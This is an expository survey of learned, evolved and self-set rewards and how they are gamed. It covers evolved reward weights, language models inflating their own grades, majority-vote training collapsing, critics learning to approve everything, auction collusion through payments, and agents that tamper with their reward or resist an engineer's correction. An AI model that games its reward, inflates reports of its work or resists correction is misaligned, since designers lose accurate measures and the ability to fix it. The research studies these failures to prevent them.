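Evolved rewards can also help when teammates already share the same interests. A few months earlier, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each team of two tried to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. Each agent saw the game only as pixels from its own viewpoint.

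A match involved 4,500 actions per player and only one final result, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. The game also registered points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had a table of 13 weights, w, that turned these points, ρ, into an internal reward. Training had two objectives:

$$J_{\text{inner}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,w(\rho_t)\right],\qquad J_{\text{outer}}=\mathbb{P}(\text{the agent's team wins}).$$

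Reinforcement learning changed the policy to raise the first, and selection changed the weights to raise the second.

The population had 30 agents. At intervals, the program compared two of them, using their past results to estimate which would win if a team of copies of one played a team of copies of the other. The agent expected to lose copied the other's policy, reward weights and training settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, so a reward weight needed at least four increases to double. The agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again. Because it had copied a trained policy, it did not have to relearn the game.

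The weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. The agents also defended their base more often towards the end. A fixed reward would have had to suit both unskilled and skilled agents.

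The finished agents won more often than strong human players, and a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Agents that played against themselves and learned from the game's standard points stopped improving before they reached the level of strong humans. This comparison does not isolate the effect of evolved rewards, because the finished agents also had a more elaborate memory and trained with a varied population. Jaderberg and colleagues list as a limitation that their selection method is greedy. It copies whatever is winning now and may discard a reward that would have produced better play later.

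### RULE

Both systems select on a score chosen by the researchers, which is the group's apple count in one and victory in the other. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to do without such a score. Bailey argues that any permanent objective will continue to direct behaviour even after conditions change in ways its author did not foresee. In Bailey's simulation, agents pass on their reward functions by having offspring, and no program ranks the agents.

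The agents are round creatures called Ents, which live among plants in a simulated landscape. They move, eat, grow and collect objects. An Ent with enough body mass and stored energy can enter a state in which it produces an offspring when another Ent touches it. At the initial settings, Ents die of old age after at most 200 simulated seconds, or earlier if they starve or other Ents eat them.

At each step, an Ent's reward is

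$$R=f\,\theta_{\text{food}}+b\,\theta_{\text{birth}}+p\,\theta_{\text{pain}}+\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Delta C_j\,\theta_j.$$

Here f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced and p measures pain, which includes dying early. ΔC_j is the change in the Ent's holdings of one of four "currencies", which include coins. Each coefficient θ sets how much the event is worth. Bailey set the initial coefficients to 0.3 for food, 1 for birth, 0.3 for coins and 0.1 for the other currencies. The coefficient for pain stayed at −1.

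An Ent inherits its coefficients from its mother, along with a set of expectations. The expectation E_i(τ) is how much reward an Ent should have accumulated from component i by age τ, where ages fall into 20-second bins. When an Ent becomes a mother, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) compares this with A_i, the reward it has actually accumulated. Its offspring inherits

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\beta_i\,\operatorname{sgn}(A_i-E_i(\tau)),\qquad E_i'(\tau)=E_i(\tau)+\alpha_i\,\operatorname{sgn}(A_i-E_i(\tau)),$$

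where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The sizes of the steps, α and β, are constants. For coins, β is 0.0114, so a mother that inherited a coefficient of 0.3 passes on about 0.311 if it earned more from coins than expected and about 0.289 if it earned less. How much more or less makes no difference. To fall from 0.3 to 0.04, the coefficient needs about 23 more downward steps than upward ones along a line of mothers.

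Expectations have to change too, because A_i already includes the coefficient. If a mother passed on a higher coin reward with the old expectation, its offspring could exceed that expectation just by collecting the same number of coins, and the coefficient would keep rising. Even with changing expectations, Bailey found that large coefficient steps always drove the rewards to their upper or lower limits, so Bailey chose smaller steps.

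All Ents share one policy network, which keeps learning from the whole population's experience. Bailey does not list an Ent's own coefficients among the network's inputs, so an Ent that inherits a high reward for coins apparently cannot act on it individually. Its reward only shifts the shared policy slightly towards collecting coins. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote. If Ents that happen to spend less time on coins have more offspring, more of the next generation will inherit a lower coin reward, and the shared policy will gradually come to neglect coins.

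### Coins, vitamins and poisons

To test RULE, Bailey gave the Ents an initial reward for collecting coins, which had no use and took time and energy to collect. Bailey trained the population until it could sustain itself and reliably collected coins. With that policy fixed, populations survived constant supplies of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents spent too little time eating and reproducing.

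In the main experiment, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins every 10 seconds. After 10,000 seconds it had reached 107 in the slower version and 150 in the faster one, and it kept rising. Bailey compared six conditions. In some, labelled "evolving bodies" in the table, inherited body traits such as size and lifespan could also mutate. The table gives the number of populations that survived in each condition or, if none did, the average time of collapse.

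| Condition | Faster rise | Slower rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Fixed policy, evolving bodies | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Learning, fixed rewards, evolving bodies | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Learning with RULE | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Learning with RULE, evolving bodies | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 |

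All populations survived when the coin supply stayed at its starting level, so continued learning was not harmful in itself. With a rising supply, learning under fixed rewards only delayed the collapse. With RULE and bodies that did not evolve, the coin coefficient in surviving populations fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, while the coefficients for food and birth hardly changed. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food for them.

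The fixed-reward populations could have earned more total reward by collecting fewer coins, living longer and having more offspring, so they did not necessarily fail because their reward favoured extinction. Bailey concedes that many repeated attempts might have led them to such a policy, but each population had only one continuous run and died out before it found one.

Evolving bodies helped only when the coin supply rose slowly. The Ents then became smaller and shorter-lived. Their populations were the largest in the study, big enough to collect nearly all the coins without collapsing. When the supply rose faster, every population died out. Bailey suggests that harmful mutations reduced the populations before their rewards could adapt.

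Bailey then made the coins either beneficial ("vitamins") or harmful. A strong vitamin gave an Ent 10 units of energy and multiplied its chance of becoming ready to reproduce by 5, while a weak one gave 0.5 units and multiplied the chance by 1.25. All 12 populations given vitamins survived. The coefficient for collecting vitamins rose to its maximum of 1, in about 4,000 seconds for strong vitamins and 8,000 for weak ones. The reward for eating fell to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, as the Ents came to rely on vitamins for energy.

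A weak "poison" removed 0.5 units of energy and halved the chance of reproducing. Nine of 12 populations survived it, and their coefficient for collecting it fell to 0.01. A strong poison removed 2 units and cut the chance to a tenth, and none of 12 populations survived. Bailey attributes the difference to how quickly the supply rose, but the supply rose faster for the strong poison, so speed, strength or both could explain the difference.

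In the last experiment, Bailey trained a population in a world without coins, with a coin coefficient of only 0.001, and then added either coins or vitamins. The coefficient for useless coins stayed near zero for 20,000 seconds, while the one for vitamins began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 at about 15,000. Bailey appears to report only one run of each. The vitamin result also depended on a coefficient that was already in the reward function. RULE cannot add new components, so the Ents could not have learned to value an event that Bailey had left out.

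Bailey reports fixed-reward runs only for the experiment with the rising coin supply, not with vitamins or poisons, and did not compare RULE with a meta-gradient or with coefficients that change at random. The results therefore show that revising rewards helped populations survive the rising coin supply, but not that inherited expectations are a particularly good way to revise them.

### Persistence as a standard

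Survival is a poor substitute for a designer's objective. If Bailey had built the Ents to collect coins, the main experiment would count as a failure, because most of the populations that survived did so by giving up coin collecting. The same could happen with delivery robots if those that kept their batteries charged passed on their reward functions, because robots that spent less time delivering and more time charging would leave more copies.

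A designer could tie robots' survival to their job by giving them electricity only when they deliver parcels. Survival would then be a proxy for the designer's objective, and the proxy would fail if a robot could survive without delivering parcels, for example by finding an unguarded socket. Bailey suggests analogies for other settings, such as simulated firms that have money instead of energy and go bankrupt instead of dying. Agents that do not reproduce could periodically replace themselves with updated versions. Bailey has not tested these ideas.

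Even in the simulation, both survival and Bailey's design choices influenced the rewards. Bailey writes that the Ents adapted without explicit encouragement to survive, but their reward function always included a penalty of 1 for early death and initially included a reward of 1 for each birth. Bailey also chose the available actions, the seven components of the reward function, their starting values and limits, and the size of each update. RULE had no explicit score, but Bailey adjusted the initial rewards and traits by trial and error until the first population could sustain itself.

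Bailey also argues that the final coefficients may not reveal what a population's behaviour achieves. Suppose the reward for eating rises to its maximum while the others fall. The population might need more food, or heavy eating might have spread because it starved a rival species and left more space for the Ents. An observer who saw only the coefficients could not tell these explanations apart.

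## How self-set rewards are gamed

Any reward that misses part of what the designer wants can lead to reward hacking. Agents that can influence their rewards have further ways to score well without doing the task. An update rule may raise the reward without improving performance on the task, or an agent may grade its own work too generously. A learned reward may lead agents to optimize a flawed objective too well, and agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Researchers have proved that some of these failures can occur, observed others in experiments and only conjectured the rest.

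### Rewards that raise themselves

Suppose a robot starts in a room whose door opens only at step 2. If the robot leaves then, it gets a reward of 10 and the episode ends. Otherwise it stays until step 20 and gets nothing. If the robot can also give itself a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the room, leaving earns 12 (2 + 10) and staying earns 20, so the robot learns to stay.

| Self-granted reward per step | Total for leaving | Total for staying | Better choice for the robot | Designer's objective |
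|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Leave | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10 | Leave | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | Stay | 0 |

Staying becomes the better choice once the self-granted reward exceeds 10/18, or about 0.56. A rule that adjusts this reward to increase the robot's own total will eventually pass that point, because raising the reward by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the total if the robot leaves and 2 if it stays. The reward therefore grows until it reaches whatever limit the program sets. An outer step like LIIR's would instead lower a bonus that made the robot more likely to stay, because it counts only the 10 for leaving.

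A self-granted reward doesn't always change behaviour. If the robot kept receiving 1 per step until step 20 even after leaving, it would earn 30 by leaving and 20 by staying, so it would still leave. The bonus does harm in the original example because it stops when the robot leaves.

The arithmetic proves that such a rule can fail, but the multi-agent systems described so far mostly avoid it. LIIR, LIO and the capture-the-flag agents evaluate a change in an agent's reward by results that don't include the changed reward. Gershman worries that an agent might declare every state rewarding, but this is still a conjecture about agents with more freedom than these. In practice, the closest cases are language models that grade their own work.

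### Agents that grade themselves

A language model that grades itself can raise its reward by giving itself a higher grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting proved a lemma about when such manipulation is the best policy, then tested whether models learned it.

The lemma concerns rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes that one action, manipulation, always yields an expected reward of 1 and is available in every state. It also assumes that no honest action yields more than r on average, where r is below 1. Manipulating at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn. An honest action followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so the advantage of manipulating is at least

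$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r>0.$$

If γ is 0.9 and honest work earns at most 0.8 on average, manipulating is worth 10 and an honest step at most 9.8. The proof depends heavily on the assumptions that manipulation carries no penalty, never fails and never leads anyone to intervene. The lemma also describes only the best policy, which a learning agent may not find.

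Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

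The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the grade's effect on the reward. In the summarization task, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

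More than half of the inflation appeared even when grades didn't count. Some of it may come from the external score, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference, so even a good summary can score well below 1. The difference of 0.37 is a better estimate of what the incentive added.

Inflation was smaller when the right answer was clear, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward. However, correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so Mistral may have kept a skill it already had.

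These observations come from two small models and a very simple manipulation. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so in ways that are harder to notice. Africa and Ting also conjecture, but did not test, that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether it is deployed.

### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

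In a less direct form of self-grading, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns 1. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The reward changes as the model learns because the most common answer depends on the current policy, so the same answer to the same question may earn 1 at one point in training and 0 at another.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does. If the most common answer has probability p, a complete update raises it to

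$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The theorem concludes that the probability approaches 1, on the assumptions that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Whether the answer is correct makes no difference. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result for whichever answer the model initially considers most likely.

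A self-generated reward can improve a model whose most common answers are usually right. He et al. used one to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first the model matched or outperformed one trained with the correct answers, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy on separate tests fell. The researchers tried five self-generated rewards and tuned four settings for each, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable combination of settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the overall probability of an answer led to very short answers, while rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

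*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reported a sudden jump in the majority-vote reward just as accuracy collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a collapsed model that was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed on the answer, so they earned the full reward.

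Collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. In He and colleagues' experiments, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Even when almost all the initial majority answers to 32 problems were wrong, the model improved on other tests. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the effect of size to the parameters that problems share. An update for one problem also shifts the answers to others, and with enough problems a small shared shift can reinforce itself until the model often gives the same answer to everything. Removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse in a small language model, and restoring it made the model collapse again.

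Idealised training provably tends to reinforce the majority answer, and several groups have observed the collapse. Safeguards can delay it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Models that grade one another

Several models that grade one another can all learn to be generous. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, tried to prevent this by giving them opposing interests. For each question, a randomly chosen model proposes a solution, another random choice determines which model looks for mistakes in it, and a third determines which model gives it a score τ of 1, 2 or 3. The rewards are

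$$r_{\text{solver}}=\frac{\tau-1}{2},\qquad r_{\text{critic}}=\frac{3-\tau}{2}.$$

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, and a score of 1 gives the solver 0 and the critic 1. The scorer receives 0 for any valid score and −1 for one in the wrong format, so which valid score it chooses doesn't affect its own reward for that step.

After training with this design, four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did better than untrained copies on all seven tests, in each of four ways of using them. A single model answering directly gained between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 52.6% to 72.4% on school maths questions, came when models worked together through AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents.

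Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the design, using two models. Without the separate scoring step, the critics decided directly whether to support a solution, earned rewards for agreeing with one another, and learned to approve everything. The models' rewards climbed from about 0.8 towards 1.0, while their test results fell below those of the untrained model. Without critics, the models became stricter judges and their rewards fell, but their test results also ended below the untrained model's. Opposing interests therefore mattered, and having more than one model was not enough. The main tests used only 2,000 training questions, and longer training might reveal a weakness, as it did with majority voting.

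A separate judge can have biases that another model learns to exploit. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model predicted how an environment would respond to an agent, and a judge scored the predictions. The model could raise its score by adding praise for itself, without predicting any better. The researchers responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules, which gave no credit for such praise.

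A small number of correct answers can also stabilise training that relies on self-grading. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that judged its own solutions and, after long training, learned to write wrong ones that it then accepted. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of the questions stabilised the training.

Self-grading may also work better when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target and then check their own solutions. Around step 200, the rewards the models gave themselves became less accurate as the models exploited the checks, but accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions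 succeeded with both.

### Serving a flawed objective

Judging a new internal reward by the designer's objective helps only as far as that objective reflects what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, express hackability, the property introduced earlier, as a condition on two policies π and π′:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

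where J₁ is the expected return under the stand-in and J₂ is the expected return under the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives the robot 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values at 2. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided that the robot either always or never cleans each room.

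This protection is lost when policies can choose randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy reward, which counts only the attic and bedroom, gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. For any finite set of policies, some useful stand-in differs from the true reward without being hackable, but this exception doesn't generally protect policy-gradient agents because they learn action probabilities.

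The definition counts even pairs of policies that no learner is likely to find, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to stand-in rewards that correlate with the true reward under a chosen reference policy. Such a stand-in is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

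Reward hacking under fixed rewards is well documented. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. Skalse and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built flawed rewards and observed hacking in five of nine settings. The true reward may rise with the stand-in reward for some time and then suddenly collapse, so early success is not enough to show that a stand-in is safe.

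A learned internal reward could make a flaw in the task score more damaging by helping agents find it. A delivery robot that learns directly from a flawed score might never discover that parking in a distant side bay earns a high score. If the robot instead learns from an internal reward, the outer step adjusts that reward to raise the task score, and would lead the robot to the bay if it succeeded. It is only a conjecture that learned rewards often make hacking worse in practice. Researchers could test it directly by training agents with and without learned rewards on the same flawed score.

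Changing the reward can also help correct a flaw in it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing with a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. With this reward alone, the score kept rising while results on external tests eventually declined. Baldo and colleagues then had a language model inspect responses during training and write penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model appeared to encourage. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and the external results improved. The correction depends on the language model detecting those habits.

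### Cooperation at others' expense

Payments between agents can benefit everyone who takes part and harm somebody else. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies people who use learning agents to play a repeated game for them. Each person first sets a fixed rule for what their agent will pay the others after each possible outcome. The agents then learn from the game's payoffs, plus the payments they receive and minus those they make. In the long run, each agent does at least as well on average as it would have by always choosing the best single action.

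In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth 10 to one bidder and 8 to another, and both bid what it is worth to them, the first wins and pays 8. But the first bidder's agent could always bid 10 and pay the second bidder's agent 0.1 whenever the second agent bids zero. The second agent could win only by paying 10 for an item worth 8 to its bidder, so it bids zero and takes the 0.1. The first agent then pays nothing for the item beyond that 0.1. Its rule also commits it to an enormous payment if it bids anything but 10, which makes it too expensive for the second bidder to pay it to bid less.

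In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. The best payment of this simple kind is then 4, half the second bidder's value, made whenever the second agent bids zero. Both agents vary their bids between 0 and 4. The table gives average results per auction, calculated from Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas. The first row assumes both agents bid what the item is worth to them.

| | First bidder | Second bidder | Seller |
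|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no payments | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Second-price, with payments | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| First-price, no payments | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| First-price, with payments | 3.6 | 4 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the three results add up to only 9.4 because the second bidder, who values the item less, wins about 29% of the time. Payments probably cost the seller less in a second-price auction than the table suggests, because earlier work found that learning agents lower the price somewhat even without payments.

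Kolumbus and colleagues proved that if nobody is making payments, some bidder gains by starting to pay. The second-price auction has an approximate equilibrium in which the seller earns money only while the agents are still learning. In the first-price auction with two bidders, every equilibrium with payments leaves both bidders better off and the seller with less. The first-price results cover learning algorithms that favour whatever has worked best on average. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the agents' bids closely matched the predictions.

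In a two-player game, neither player can end up worse off in an equilibrium of the payment game than without payments. A player who was losing out could restore the original game by handing back every payment received and making no others. The payment rules also stay fixed, so neither player can do what the giver did in Chelărescu's version of LIO, which was to stop paying once the other agent had formed a habit. With three or more players, nobody can cancel payments between the others, so a third player may lose, as the seller does in the auctions.

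In this model, people choose the payment rules. Agents might discover such rules themselves, and payments might spread through markets such as online advertising, but both ideas are conjectures. Kolumbus and colleagues do point to a related existing practice, in which trading programs on blockchains pay to have their transactions processed first.

### Why a rising reward no longer shows progress

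In the first-price auction, the bidders' total payoff rises from 2 to 7.6, but the total including the seller falls from 10 to 9.4. A researcher who recorded only the bidders' payoffs could see this as successful cooperation.

Under a fixed reward, a rising reward curve shows at least that the policy has become better at earning that reward. When the reward function also changes, the curve combines the effects of the new reward and the new behaviour. In the room example, the robot's total reward rises from 10 to 20 while its score on the designer's objective falls from 10 to 0. Scoring the old behaviour with the new reward separates the two effects. The old behaviour, leaving, would now earn 12, so 2 of the 10 extra points come from the change in reward and 8 from the change in behaviour. Scoring the new behaviour with the original reward gives 0, which shows that the robot no longer achieves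 the designer's objective.

A flat or falling reward curve can be just as misleading. In *CoMAS*, the rewards stayed near 0.5 in the version that improved the models, while they rose in one failed version and fell in the other. Since the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, their average would be 0.5 whether the solutions were getting better or worse.

Designers therefore need to measure their objective separately from the self-set reward, and for language models this usually requires some correct answers. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) trained models without correct answers, but used validation questions with known answers to stop each successful run at its highest accuracy. Stopping early did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which got worse from the start under every self-generated reward.

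He et al. suggest using the step at which majority-vote training collapses to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training. They define collapse as the point at which the accuracy of the self-given rewards falls below 1%. Measuring that accuracy requires correct answers, although they describe their measure as needing none.

A measurement can also stop being independent if designers use it to choose between reward functions or decide when to stop training, because they will favour whatever raises it, including behaviour that exploits its flaws. A result that plays no part in those choices is more reliable. In Jaderberg and colleagues' capture-the-flag system, for example, agents evolved their reward weights by competing with one another, and matches against human players provided a separate test.

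## When an agent has reason to change or protect its reward

In most of the systems described so far, a rule outside the policy changes the rewards, and the agents do not plan for the change. A more capable agent might foresee a change to its reward function, or discover how to change it itself. It might seek, ignore or resist the change, depending on how it values the future.

### Three ways to value a changed future

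In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent whose every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the reward function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current reward function or select any other at any time. Every reward function gives values from 0 to 1, and the designers judge the agent by the one it started with, u₁.

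Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of valuing an action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{t}+\gamma V_t^{\pi}\right]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{t}+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here u_t is the agent's current reward function and u_{t+1} is the one it selects for the next step. V is the value of all later steps, and its subscript t means that the agent also scores those steps by u_t. The superscript is the policy the agent expects to follow, either its current policy π or the policy π_{t+1} that the change will produce.

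Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.6 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so continuing to deliver parcels has a total discounted value of 6. While it works, it can also select a new reward function that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to deliver parcels, and its aimless movements would earn only 0.1 per step under the original reward function.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to follow | Value of keeping its reward | Value of changing it |
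|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new reward function | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present reward function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present reward function | The changed policy | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that always choosing a reward function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, because no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its behaviour. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its reward function with "return 1". It then has no reason to play well, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from changing the function back. Ordinary reinforcement learning is closest to the hedonistic case because it counts whatever reward arrives. Africa and Ting's models, for example, learned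 to inflate their own grades.

For the ignorant agent, the choice of modification provably makes no difference to an action's value. The agent therefore neither seeks nor avoids changes, so it could ruin its own reward function by accident.

The realistic agent has foresight and uses current-reward evaluation, meaning that it judges a possible change to its reward function by the reward function it has now. If this agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal under its original reward function, u₁, at least in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals, and Hibbard gave a version of the proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain,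 but Everitt and colleagues showed that the agent stays safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions modify it and how, and that neither its rewards nor its predictions about the world depend on the modifications themselves. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since its value function is the same measure the designers use to judge performance. The proof also leaves a gap, because the chess program would not replace its reward function but might still alter the chessboard software to report wins.

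### Protecting a reward from correction

The realistic agent protects a bad reward function as firmly as a good one. In the widened corridor, for example, if an engineer removed the outdated bonus, the robot would pass its partner instead of stepping aside. That change in behavior is worth 4 an hour instead of 5 under the robot's current reward function, so the robot has a reason to keep the engineer away.

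Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. If a realistic agent's reward function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected reward.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for agents that would neither tamper with their rewards nor resist correction. In their main example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two switches that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. The table gives the optimal behaviour, derived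 theoretically, for three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward arrives | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses current-reward evaluation and foresees changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses current-reward evaluation and ignores future changes | Walks past the user, leaves the switches alone, and collects diamonds |

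The agent that ignores future changes plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. This indifference, which made it liable to damage itself in the earlier example, makes it correctable here. But it also has no reason to seek correction, so it would have gone on collecting rocks if the user had not been in its way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

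An agent's learning algorithm may affect whether it plans for changes to its reward function. SARSA estimates the value of the actions an agent will actually take, while Q-learning estimates the value of taking the best action each time. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA may naturally account for such changes and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

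Researchers have used diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. The arrows in these diagrams show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the agent has a reason to interfere, but without one it has no reason to, however capable it is.

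For the agent that foresees changes, preserving its reward function is the only possible reason to influence it if three assumptions hold:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- It carries no information about what will happen in the world.
- The reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on which reward function the agent has by then.

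The agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence the reward function if privacy and the assumption about states both hold.

To use current-reward evaluation, an agent must also be able to apply its present reward function to imagined futures. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that this is easiest when the agent knows its reward function. Many learning agents receive only the function's outputs.

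None of this stops an agent from tampering with the information its reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The 2021 paper discusses basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, formed from everything it has seen, instead of on its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures would not believe it had collected diamonds. For this to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent must sometimes be able to tell from its observations whether it has done the task.

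### Reward learning that an agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward function from people may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Succeeding in that career is worth 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor, so the child scores higher by learning that it should be a banker. How much the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would answer.

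| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same: both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent: each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Can change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

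Reward learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the world that the agent cannot change determine the right reward function. The agent's history, h, then serves only as evidence about which world, μ, it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

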